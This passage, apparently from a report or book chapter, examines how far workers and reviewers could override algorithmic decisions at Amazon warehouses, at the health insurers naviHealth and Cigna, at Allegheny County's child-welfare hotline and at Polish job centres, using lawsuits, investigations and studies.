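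The standard depends on how workers perform relative to each other. In a warehouse of 1,000 people, 50 are in the bottom 5% however well everybody works, so a manager can coach one of them out of that group only if somebody else falls into it. When slow workers speed up or leave, the next reset makes the standard harder to meet for those who stay.

A trainer told one worker, Alex, that the rate was 400 items an hour, and Alex later heard it was 450. Alex also said that often only one or two people hit the target. That doesn't fit a threshold that 75% of workers reach, unless managers quote a higher number than the one that triggers warnings. They may do so to motivate people, but a worker who doesn't know the real threshold can't tell whether a warning is a mistake.

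The manager's own script is clearest for time off task. Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023), which the campaign group Foxglove published, gives these steps for one site:

1. Each shift, the manager opens a tracking tool with fixed settings. These seem to allow ten minutes for the meeting at the start of a shift, five minutes for a gap between scans, and nothing for a late return from a break.
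2. The manager uses the tool to find the "top offender" on the team.
3. The manager may talk to that worker on the floor, to find out whether any "true barriers" justify a deduction.

Managers at JFK8, Amazon's warehouse on Staten Island in New York, had similar instructions in 2019. They had to ask the top offender about every unproductive stretch and discipline the worker "when appropriate", according to a Vice report in the AI Incident Database. Sample records listed time in the bathroom, time spent "talking to another Amazon associate", a trip to the wrong floor, and 11 minutes that a worker "does not remember".

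Gurley, who wrote the Vice report, gives the penalties for one day's total. Earlier warnings counted for 12 months.

| Time off task in one day | No earlier warning | After a first written warning | After a final written warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 minutes | First written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 60–119 minutes | Final written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
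| 120 minutes or more | Dismissal | Dismissal | Dismissal |

Under these rules, half an hour on each of three days in a year was enough for Amazon to fire someone.

Talking with workers on the floor gives managers a real chance to override the software. A manager who knows that the conveyor stopped for 20 minutes can take 20 minutes off the total. But the tool ranks workers against one another, so even a shift in which everyone worked hard has a top offender. The New York Times' *The Amazon That Customers Don't See* (2021) found that the system treated the worker as at fault by default. If the manager is too busy to investigate, or the worker can't account for 11 minutes that morning, that default stands. Amazon could have chosen the opposite default and counted a gap only after a manager had confirmed it.

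### A lawyer's letter and Amazon's denial

In April 2019, *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) revealed a letter that cast doubt on how much managers decided. An Amazon lawyer had sent the letter, dated 4 September 2018, to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labour law, in answer to a dismissed worker's complaint. CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* quotes the letter as saying that Amazon's system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon had fired about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at its Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year, about a tenth of the warehouse's workforce.

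Amazon replied that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed people. It said the letter was in error and that it was correcting the record with the board, according to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*. Human Resources Online's *Amazon uses AI to evaluate and sack warehouse workers* reports that Amazon also said supervisors can override the process.

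According to KUOW's summary of the letter, managers could stop a warning for time off task if the worker's explanation satisfied them, but after several warnings the dismissal was automatic. If that was right, managers had no authority over the dismissal itself, and a manager who had let a doubtful warning stand, thinking it was only a warning, could not withdraw it later.

Each version suited its audience. Saying that software made the dismissals helps before a labour board, because a dismissal that no supervisor chose is hard to portray as retaliation. Saying that supervisors could override the software helps with the public, which tends to dislike the idea of software firing people. Both versions could be nearly true if software issued every notice and supervisors could cancel them but rarely did. A count of cancelled notices would show whether the power to override made much difference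 in practice, but Amazon does not appear to have published one.

### How many notices went through

Amazon issued more than 13,000 "disciplines" at its JFK8 warehouse in the year to April 2020, when it had about 5,300 employees there, according to a Reuters investigation that Star Vision News republished. The figure, which one of Amazon's own lawyers gave in court papers, counts notices that managers did not stop. It works out at about two and a half per job, but somewhat fewer per person because of staff turnover. It also seems to cover every kind of notice, not only those for slow work.

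Some of the notices are hard to defend, and managers would have needed very little discretion to let them go. Reuters' *Behind Amazon’s 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) describes a New York worker who got one for making four errors in a week while picking more than 15,800 items correctly. A New Jersey worker got one for going four minutes over a break, although Amazon offers a five-minute grace period for walking.

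Amazon told Reuters that these notices did not accurately reflect its current policies. In June 2021 it said it had begun averaging time off task over a longer period before managers approached a worker, but did not say how long. This is sensible because a breakdown that idles a worker for 40 minutes on one day out of ten averages four minutes a day, so nobody has to override a false alarm.

The best evidence that Amazon waived penalties on any scale is anecdotal. Michael Garrigan, an entry-level manager at its Phoenix warehouses from 2020 to early 2022, said the company was so worried about losing workers that it rolled back the policies managers had to enforce. Fortune (2022) reports that managers joked it didn't matter what they wrote people up for, because "HR was gonna exempt it". The New York Times also found that Amazon paused dismissals for low output during the pandemic.

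So Amazon could set its rules aside when it wanted to. But these exemptions came from above the managers and were due to a shortage of workers, so they aren't evidence of whether the software was right in any one case. Managers and others seem to have had less success in getting the rules themselves changed. According to a December 2024 report by the US Senate's health, education, labour and pensions (HELP) committee, Amazon required low-level managers to audit workers and rejected proposals to change its discipline for slow work.

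### Staffing software that managers switched off

Amazon has conceded that its algorithms are imperfect and says that most processes in its warehouses allow for human intervention, BloombergQuint reports. In 2026 the company was planning to allow less human intervention in deciding who works where.

Business Insider described the plans in June and July, from internal documents and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The Chinese summary in IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026) lists three tools:

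- DOPLERS computes staffing plans.
- Full Facility Load Balancing recommends moving workers from one area to another.
- Right Link Station automatically records when workers in support roles sign in.

Amazon's Full Facility Load Balancing system forecasts package volumes and recalculates staffing about every three minutes, according to AI Brief's *Amazon tests AI system for moving warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Documents projected that it could save nearly seven million labour hours and $193 million a year. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) reports that Amazon disputes these numbers because they come from hypothetical models. The projected savings work out to about $28 an hour, which looks like the cost of employing someone, so the $193 million is probably just what Amazon would no longer spend on those hours.

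Many of the managers in the messages ignored recommendations, asked engineers to turn off the automatic controls, or wanted site leaders to have their own off switch. Shortly after Amazon first tested enforcement, one site manager asked for it to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager suspended it within minutes. The site manager had far more authority over the software than the nurse Melissa Beebe had over a sepsis alert, but that authority depended on the goodwill of whoever was reading the chat.

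Managers complained that the software recommended cutting staff after a brief dip in packages, pulled people away from urgent work, and stopped managers from reassigning idle workers. One manager blamed the automatic reassignments for packages that kept circling the building instead of going through the first time. Another complaint was that workers could not take new tasks while the systems synchronised, which is an ordinary software fault unrelated to human judgment.

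The most quoted objection comes from a manager in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), who asked whether the software understood that Henry, who is six foot three and weighs 250 pounds, is "way better at chasing" than Henrietta, who is 67 and under five feet tall. People do differ, and a plan that ignores this will sometimes fail. But the manager was judging Henrietta by her age and size, while Amazon records every item she scans, so better software might be fairer to her on this point than the manager is.

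Amazon's planners concluded that recommendations were not enough. "Enforcement is our highest-leverage mechanism and we're doubling down," one document reads, and "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." The company planned to limit how far managers could depart from the software's staffing recommendations, which would make an advisory script binding. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) reports that Amazon also set a target for reducing manual interventions.

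Amazon said the story's premise was wrong. It said it was testing the tools at a small number of US sites to give managers better information, and that managers still made the staffing decisions. It also said that the quotations came from an early planning document, and that the Slack channel held only a few managers, who were there to give critical feedback. That is a good reason not to treat the complaints as typical. A channel for reporting problems will contain mostly problems, and nobody outside Amazon knows how many recommendations managers accepted without comment. Amazon's reply covers who made the decisions during the pilot, so it does less to answer the documents about enforcement, which describe what Amazon wanted afterwards.

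### Hidden hours

Some managers worked around the software rather than argue with it. According to the documents, some sites assigned more people than they needed, exploited loopholes, or edited time records by hand to hide hours. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* describes managers using such loopholes to add staff hours.

These workarounds are *covert overrides*. The manager replaces the system's instruction, but the records show that the manager followed it. Unlike an open override, a covert one hides the manager's disagreement from the engineers, and it can also corrupt the data that the software runs on.

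Suppose the software assigns 20 people to an area that needs 24 to handle 2,400 packages an hour. The manager brings in four more and hides their hours. The records then show 20 people handling 120 packages an hour each, when 24 people actually handled 100 each. The next time 2,400 packages are due, the records will be good evidence that 20 people are enough, and the manager will have to hide four people again. If the manager had openly refused the plan, the engineers would have learned that it was four people short.

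Hard enforcement would stop the open overrides first, because the software can block those. It would have less effect on managers who edit the time records, and it would give other managers a reason to do the same.

### Can Amazon measure accuracy while managers override?

One of the documents argues that Amazon needs enforcement to truly measure how accurate the algorithm is.

It is hard to tell from a shift's results whether a manager was right to override the software. Suppose the software recommends moving five people from packing to unloading, and the manager keeps them in packing. Amazon sees how the shift went, but not how it would have gone if they had moved. If unloading falls behind, the software may have been right, but unloading might have fallen behind even with the extra five people. Looking only at the recommendations that managers accepted doesn't solve the problem, because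 managers probably accept the easy ones.

But the argument goes too far, since Amazon can check much of the software's work without enforcement. If the software forecasts 4,000 packages between two and three o'clock, someone can count how many arrive. Amazon can check the complaint about brief dips just as easily, by using the logs to see whether volume recovered ten minutes after the software recommended a cut, regardless of what the manager did.

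Each override is a report that the software may be wrong, but the planners also seem to have treated overrides mainly as interference. Wikipedia's developers improved ClueBot by taking such reports seriously. The reports are not always reliable. RTI's observers judged that most of the changes teachers made to their lessons did harm, though those teachers generally meant well. Warehouse managers may also have a private motive. Some wanted to keep workers to protect their own area's productivity, which leaves another manager's area short of workers.

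A falling number of manual interventions doesn't show whether managers made fewer good overrides or fewer selfish ones. The number could fall because the software improved, because managers gave up, or because they had switched to hiding hours, and it would fall to zero if Amazon removed the button.

An experiment could do better. Managers would keep a button for rejecting a recommendation and would give a reason each time they pressed it. A lottery would then decide whether the rejection took effect or the software's instruction stood. Amazon would compare results only for the recommendations that managers had tried to reject:

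*value of overrides = average result when the rejection took effect − average result when the software's instruction stood*

The result has to include labour costs as well as late packages, or extra staff will nearly always look like a good idea. Amazon should also measure it separately for the manager's own area and for the whole warehouse.

| Effect of the override on the manager's area | Effect on the whole warehouse | Likely explanation |
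|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | The software was wrong |
| Better | Worse | The manager kept people whom another area needed |
| Worse | Worse | The manager was wrong |

Managers' reasons for rejecting recommendations would make the results more useful, because a single rule may not suit every rejection. Suppose that when managers cite a brief dip, the warehouse ends up with 30 late packages if their rejection stands and 50 if it is overruled, for the same labour cost. The engineers then have a fault to fix, and managers should be free to refuse such recommendations until they fix it. If the figures for rejections with no stated reason are 45 and 35, Amazon has a decent case for enforcing those recommendations.

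The lottery would need care because moving five people changes the staffing of at least two areas, so recommendations on the same shift affect one another. Amazon could mostly avoid this by drawing lots for whole shifts, but managers would soon notice that nothing they rejected was taking effect and might stop pressing the button. Managers would also need a way to stop a dangerous instruction immediately, outside the experiment.

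Hidden hours would invalidate the results, because a shift with four unrecorded people on it is not following the software, whatever the lottery decided. Managers would have to believe that openly rejecting the software's instructions would not count against them, either because the law protects people who override it or because Amazon has promised not to penalize them and kept that promise. A manager whose bosses want fewer interventions has little reason to believe this.

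## Health insurers whose reviewers were held to a prediction

The nurses, therapists and doctors who review claims for health insurers know far more about the decisions they face than most call handlers or moderators do about theirs. But reviewers at naviHealth, which UnitedHealth owns, reportedly lacked the authority to act on that knowledge, and doctors at Cigna had about a second per claim.

### The prediction and the case manager

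NaviHealth reviews nursing and rehabilitation care for Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits to older and disabled Americans. Its nH Predict tool compares a patient in a skilled nursing facility with a database of earlier patients and estimates how long the patient will stay. The database holds about six million patients, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*.

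The tool bases its predictions on how long similar patients stayed, which may not be how long they needed. Futurism quotes Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, as saying that people leave nursing homes because they have bad insurance or can't pay, and that the algorithm learns from those departures too. If naviHealth cut stays to match the predictions and then added those stays to its data, the predictions would look accurate even if they were wrong.

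A case manager, whom naviHealth calls a care coordinator, is usually a nurse or therapist. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the job roughly like this:

1. The case manager sets a date for reviewing the patient's coverage, with help from nH Predict.
2. On that date, the case manager collects records from the nursing facility and compares them with Medicare's criteria.
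3. If the patient still qualifies, the case manager approves a longer stay.
4. If the case manager can't establish that, a medical director, who is a doctor, reviews the records and decides whether to end coverage.

Case managers can approve care but can't deny it. Officially, they can keep paying for a stay that lasts longer than predicted, which is the authority a patient would most want them to have.

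### The 1% target

In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, found that naviHealth penalised case managers for using that authority too freely. Case managers had to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days, and later within 1%, regardless of differences in patients' health, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). Futurism reported that the 3% target applied in 2022 and the 1% target in 2023, and that naviHealth disciplined or fired people who missed the target.

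Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* describes the 1% as an overall target, so a short stay could presumably offset a long one. Suppose a case manager has 20 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days, for a total of 340 days. A 3% margin allows about ten extra days, and a 1% margin allows 3.4. One patient who needs another week fits within the 3% margin, but under the 1% margin the case manager has to get other patients out a total of 3.6 days early or miss the target. The prediction has become a binding script, even though the case manager may still approve any stay.

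Taking a case to superiors did not reliably help. According to STAT (2023), employees complained in 2021 that people higher up were refusing their attempts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays, including for some patients who still needed daily infusions to treat infections. The Association of Health Care Journalists adds that naviHealth's doctors deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued for more time.

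Ross and Herman obtained the records of one such patient, Walter. Two days before naviHealth issued her denial, one of its medical directors cited the predicted stay of 16.6 days and asserted that she had recovered too well to qualify. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth, so the case is better evidence of naviHealth's methods than of practices in UnitedHealth's own plans.

The staff in these accounts easily recognised what they thought were errors. Amber Lynch, a case manager naviHealth had fired, said, "I'm not an advocate, I'm just a moneymaker for this company." But people who talk to reporters are often unhappy with their employer, and we can't tell from STAT's accounts how often naviHealth's doctors agreed to a longer stay.

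### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth told STAT that the algorithm was merely a guide. In court, it says that only medical directors deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. New medical directors get eight to twelve weeks of training. UnitedHealth also says that the directors' pay does not depend on how many requests they approve or deny.

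Even if all of this is true, the target could still cause patients to lose coverage. A case manager under pressure can refer a case to a medical director instead of approving more days, which exposes the patient to a denial that a quick approval would have prevented. The extra referrals also take up the medical directors' time. NaviHealth has about 1,500 case managers working on continued stays and 122 medical directors for all its reviews. If each case manager referred one more patient a week, each medical director would have about 12 more cases to read a week.

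UnitedHealth's lawyers also claim more than their witness does. They write that medical directors have "never relied" on nH Predict to refuse prior authorization, which is approval before a patient enters a facility. They cite a sworn declaration by Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president, but she says only that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care. She adds that until May 2023, staff ran an nH Predict report when they referred one of these requests to a medical director. A doctor can see a prediction without relying on it, but the prediction may still have influenced the decision, since wrong suggestions swayed even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

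### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. Their *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who deviated from the prediction, regardless of what the patient needed.

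In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. Both depend on UnitedHealthcare's written statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make its decisions. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the patients propose to measure their losses partly by how much they overpaid for their insurance, on the theory that members paid for human judgment and did not get it.

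The most useful evidence may come from personnel records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined case managers and medical directors, going back to November 2017. The court rejected UnitedHealth's argument that case managers' performance targets were irrelevant because case managers can't deny care. The documents could show whether anyone lost their job for approving too many days.

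The court did not rule on whether nH Predict decides coverage. Its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of a wider class, with the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may have changed, because a magistrate judge extended one deadline in September and told the two sides to propose new dates for others, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026).

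### Cigna's one-second reviews

Cigna's doctors had the authority to deny claims, but they did so without opening the patient's file, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. The process is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of the conditions for which it will pay for certain tests and treatments. Software flags claims that don't match the list, and a doctor signs the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said.

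Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the same period, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed and about 10,000 hours at five minutes per file. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

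Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so a denial withholds payment rather than care. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* quotes the company as saying that only "a small subset of services" goes through PxDx.

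The best defence of PxDx came from Alan Muney, the doctor who led its development. Denying a claim by hand could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims without checking them. In many cases, then, PxDx replaced automatic payment rather than careful review. If the list is sound, it may stop a lot of wasteful spending. But any savings come from the list, and the doctor's signature does nothing to catch errors in it, even though many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

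Nick van Terheyden, a physician, ran into one of those errors when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor had evidently consulted the records and still got it wrong, so giving reviewers more time would not have prevented every error.

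Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They allege in their *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that its doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that a judge found three of the plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients can't easily tell whether PxDx was used, because the denial letter carries a doctor's signature however long the doctor spent on the claim.

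Another plaintiff left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dated 12 August, and two plaintiffs remained. Twelve days later, both sides asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

### What successful appeals can show

Critics often treat the reversal rate on appeal as an error rate. The claim that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time comes from the Lokken complaint. Potter explains that the figure refers to the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of 3.2 million denials and won more than 80% of those appeals.

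Even if every appeal reached the right answer, these figures would put only very loose limits on the share of all denials that were wrong:

*lowest possible share = share appealed × share of appeals won*

*highest possible share = 1 − (share appealed × share of appeals lost)*

| | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Denials that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged in the Lokken complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% to 99.98% |
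| All Medicare Advantage insurers, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 10% to 98% |

The true share of wrong denials depends almost entirely on the denials that nobody appealed. As with removed posts on social media, the success rate of appeals probably overstates how many of the other denials were wrong. But a very sick patient with no family nearby may be unable to appeal even an obvious error. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, and former employees said that many people would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than appeal.

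The outcome of an appeal is also an imperfect test. An insurer may reverse a denial because the patient's doctor sent new records, in which case the first reviewer may have decided reasonably on the evidence they had. Van Terheyden's first appeal failed even though he was right.

Denial rates have a similar weakness. *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) cites a Senate investigation from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. But naviHealth took over this work in July 2019 with its own staff, procedures and software, and the increase could reflect any of them.

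A random sample would be much better evidence. UnitedHealth says it offered to produce records for a random sample of the patients in the Lokken case, and that the plaintiffs never responded. It made the offer to help identify reviewers, but independent doctors could also use such files to estimate how many denials were wrong. The files would need to include some approved cases, so that the doctors didn't know what naviHealth had decided in each one.

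### New rules for medical reviewers

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent professional must decide, after considering the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds can't have done that, so the law improves on one that merely requires a doctor's review. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* notes that several other states have been considering bills on AI in coverage decisions.

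SB 1120 will probably do little for patients like Lokken, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare said in guidance that insurers may use an algorithm to predict a patient's length of stay, but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone.

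Both sets of rules cover who decides and what they must consider. Neither sets a minimum time for a review or forbids an insurer to score case managers on how closely stays match a prediction. European rules on human involvement focus more on the reviewer's authority. Under the American rules, a case manager with a 1% target can still refer a patient whose stay runs long. A doctor can still apply Medicare's criteria in good faith to the cases referred, so an auditor who checked only the doctor's decision would find nothing wrong.

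Regulators can still affect how much discretion reviewers have. UnitedHealth had separate internal rules that kept some patients, including people with cognitive impairment, from getting rehabilitation at all. STAT reports that in early November 2023 managers abruptly told reviewers to stop following these rules and use more of their own discretion. At the time, members of Congress were scrutinising Medicare Advantage insurers, and federal audits of the insurers' denials were due to start within months.

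## Welfare offices where staff could overrule a score, and where they rarely did

Public agencies also ask staff to check what software recommends. At a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, supervisors rejected the software's strongest recommendation in nearly four cases out of ten. Clerks in Polish job centres reportedly changed well under 1% of the categories that software assigned to unemployed people. These override rates alone don't prove that only the Pennsylvania staff were real overseers. The hotline provides better evidence because its software once displayed wrong scores, and researchers could later identify them.

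### A call to the Allegheny hotline

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes how staff used the original version. A typical report took 30 to 60 minutes:

1. Someone, such as a teacher or a relative, reports a concern about a child. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse, such as bodily injury or sexual abuse. In other cases, mostly of possible neglect, the county can choose.
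2. A call screener takes the details and looks up the family in the county's records.
3. The screener runs the tool, which uses more than 100 factors to estimate two risks for each child: that a court will remove the child from home within two years, and that someone will report the family again. It shows the highest result for any child as a score from 1 to 20.
4. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides.
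5. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool flags the case as a "mandatory screen-in". The supervisor can override the flag but has to justify this in writing.

The investigators who visit the family never see the score. Most scores were advisory, while the flag was mildly binding because supervisors had to complete extra paperwork to override it. Between December 2016 and November 2018, the county investigated 61% of flagged reports and 31% of those with low scores.

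The county had good reasons to want some kind of script. Screeners could always see a family's records but had little guidance on how to use them. Before the tool, they turned away one in four of the children whom the model would have rated as highest risk. They also sent investigators to 48% of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1% of those led to a child's removal within two years.

### What staff did with wrong scores

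After the launch, a fault caused some database queries to return zero whatever the records contained, so the tool computed some scores from false information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool gave when rerun on corrected inputs. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

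If staff had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not the score was correct. They did not:

| What the tool displayed | What it should have displayed | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 11–15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11–15 | The same or a lower score | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" flag | All flagged cases, right or wrong | 66% |
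| "Mandatory" flag | No flag | 57% |

Staff were good at noticing families whose score was too low. They ordered investigations of children who should have been flagged at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The investigators, who had not seen any score, tended to agree. Among the families they visited with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, but 15% of the rest.

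Staff were less good at dismissing false alarms. Outside the highest band, they investigated families whose scores were wrongly high about as often as families with correct scores in the same band. In the highest band, they discounted some wrong flags but still investigated 57% of the wrongly flagged families. Many of these families had correct scores just below the threshold, and some deserved a visit for other reasons, so the 57% is not an error rate. Staff who fear missing an abused child would also naturally check low scores more carefully than high ones.

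Evidence like this is rare. Normally nobody knows which of a system's outputs were wrong, as with Amazon's staffing software. Researchers can plant errors in a laboratory, as they did with the radiologists and their mammograms, but showing staff false scores for real children would be unethical. An agency that discovers such a fault does not have to tell anyone. Allegheny County disclosed its fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues credit it for doing so.

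The staff had information that did not depend on the score. They had heard the caller, and they could read the correct records in the county's data system. Many had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Screeners run the tool after reviewing the allegations and the family's history, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). They have probably formed a view by then, which may be why wrong scores misled them less than wrong suggestions misled the radiologists.

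All of this takes time, which the staff did not always have. In late 2017, when they were short-staffed and getting more calls, they began sorting reports into three piles by how serious they sounded, before doing the full review or running the tool. A week or two later, some reports in the "not serious" pile turned out to have high scores. The county admits it was lucky to discover the problem.

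There are two reasons to be careful with the result. The corrected score is still only a prediction, and some records changed after the call, for example when staff identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. If an investigation added facts that raised the recalculated score, the screener who requested the investigation would look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the fault did. They also ask whether screeners who have only ever worked with the tool would do as well.

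### Race and the score

Black families in Allegheny County are more likely than white families to have high scores, partly because the tool uses records such as criminal history. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, compared the staff's decisions with those of a hypothetical rule that investigates every child with a high score:

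| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Staff seem to have narrowed the gap by discounting history that they thought irrelevant. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes one as saying that a prison term ten years ago had nothing to do with the present. But the size of the gap also depends on the rule. Under this one, staff would have investigated 58% of all children. Under a rule that covered only flagged children, the gap would have been about 12 points.

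These figures replace those in an earlier paper by Cheng and colleagues, after the county supplied better data. The racial gaps barely changed, but the tool alone, which was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using it in the earlier paper, was 2 points less accurate in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is "purely theoretical", since the county never meant the tool to run alone. They studied the hotline before and after the tool arrived. Before, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child, and the tool cut this gap by 3.3 points. Most of the change came from high-risk reports, where the flag applies. Two of the three Rittenhouse researchers helped build the tool. In Stapleton and colleagues'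 data, the gap shrank much less, from 7.8 points to 7.1.

These findings are compatible. The tool may have led staff to treat families with similar histories more alike, while staff corrected for some of the history that raises Black families' scores. If so, a county that forced staff to obey the tool would lose those corrections, but scrapping the tool would make the treatment of similar families less consistent.

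### Pressure to agree

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. The tool had been in use for about five years, and four of the nine screeners had never done the job without it.

Workers described monthly meetings at which an analytics team discussed how often staff had overridden the flag. Nobody told the workers what rate was acceptable, but they sensed that in some months they had gone over it. One said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some admitted approving investigations they thought unnecessary. Investigators then complained, and the workers could not easily explain the decision to them because investigators don't see the score.

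The county asked for written reasons partly to collect feedback on wrong scores, but staff found the writing tedious and doubted that anyone used it. When replies came, they mostly explained why the score had been right. Some staff gave up giving feedback and believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before.

Staff knew little about how the scoring tool worked, because its designers worried that they would manipulate the inputs. To learn more, staff bet on what a score would be, or ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 for no apparent reason. Staff still caught some plain mistakes. They overrode one score that seemed high because it counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child.

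### The tool since then

The tool still appears to be in use, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes it in the present tense on an undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. In November 2018 the county replaced the model and stopped predicting further reports, which had turned out to be a poor guide to serious abuse. It also added a default recommendation not to investigate when scores are low.

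By April 2024 that default covered more families. It had originally required a score under 11 and no child younger than 12, but the limits were now a score of 12 or less and no child younger than seven (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). When either default applies, the screener sees a label instead of a number. Supervisors still override the defaults "regularly", and the county planned to tell screeners which kinds of override tend to improve or worsen decisions, which would be much more useful than a monthly count.

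The tool may also come up in court. NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes it, reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss a disabled couple's lawsuit, which names only people as defendants and alleges that the county took the couple's child because of their disabilities.

### Polish job centres

Poland introduced its profiling tool in 2014. A clerk interviewed each unemployed person at a computer, and software assigned the person one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. According to HIIG, a German research institute, the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers. The software assigned 2% of people the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third.

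Two of the profiles could exclude unemployed people from some programmes unless the clerk changed the result, according to a project description from NCN, Poland's science funding agency. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that the unemployed had no right to appeal, so the clerk was the main safeguard against a wrong profile.

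Clerks reportedly had too little time to consider each case and feared having to justify changes to their superiors. Either reason would be enough to explain why they changed so few profiles. An official evaluation suggests that clerks were dissatisfied with the results. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% thought the system should change.

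Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the scheme in the Constitutional Court, arguing mainly that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use. The court ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government scrapped it the following year. The court did not settle whether the clerks' power to change a profile had ever had much practical value.

### How to read an override rate

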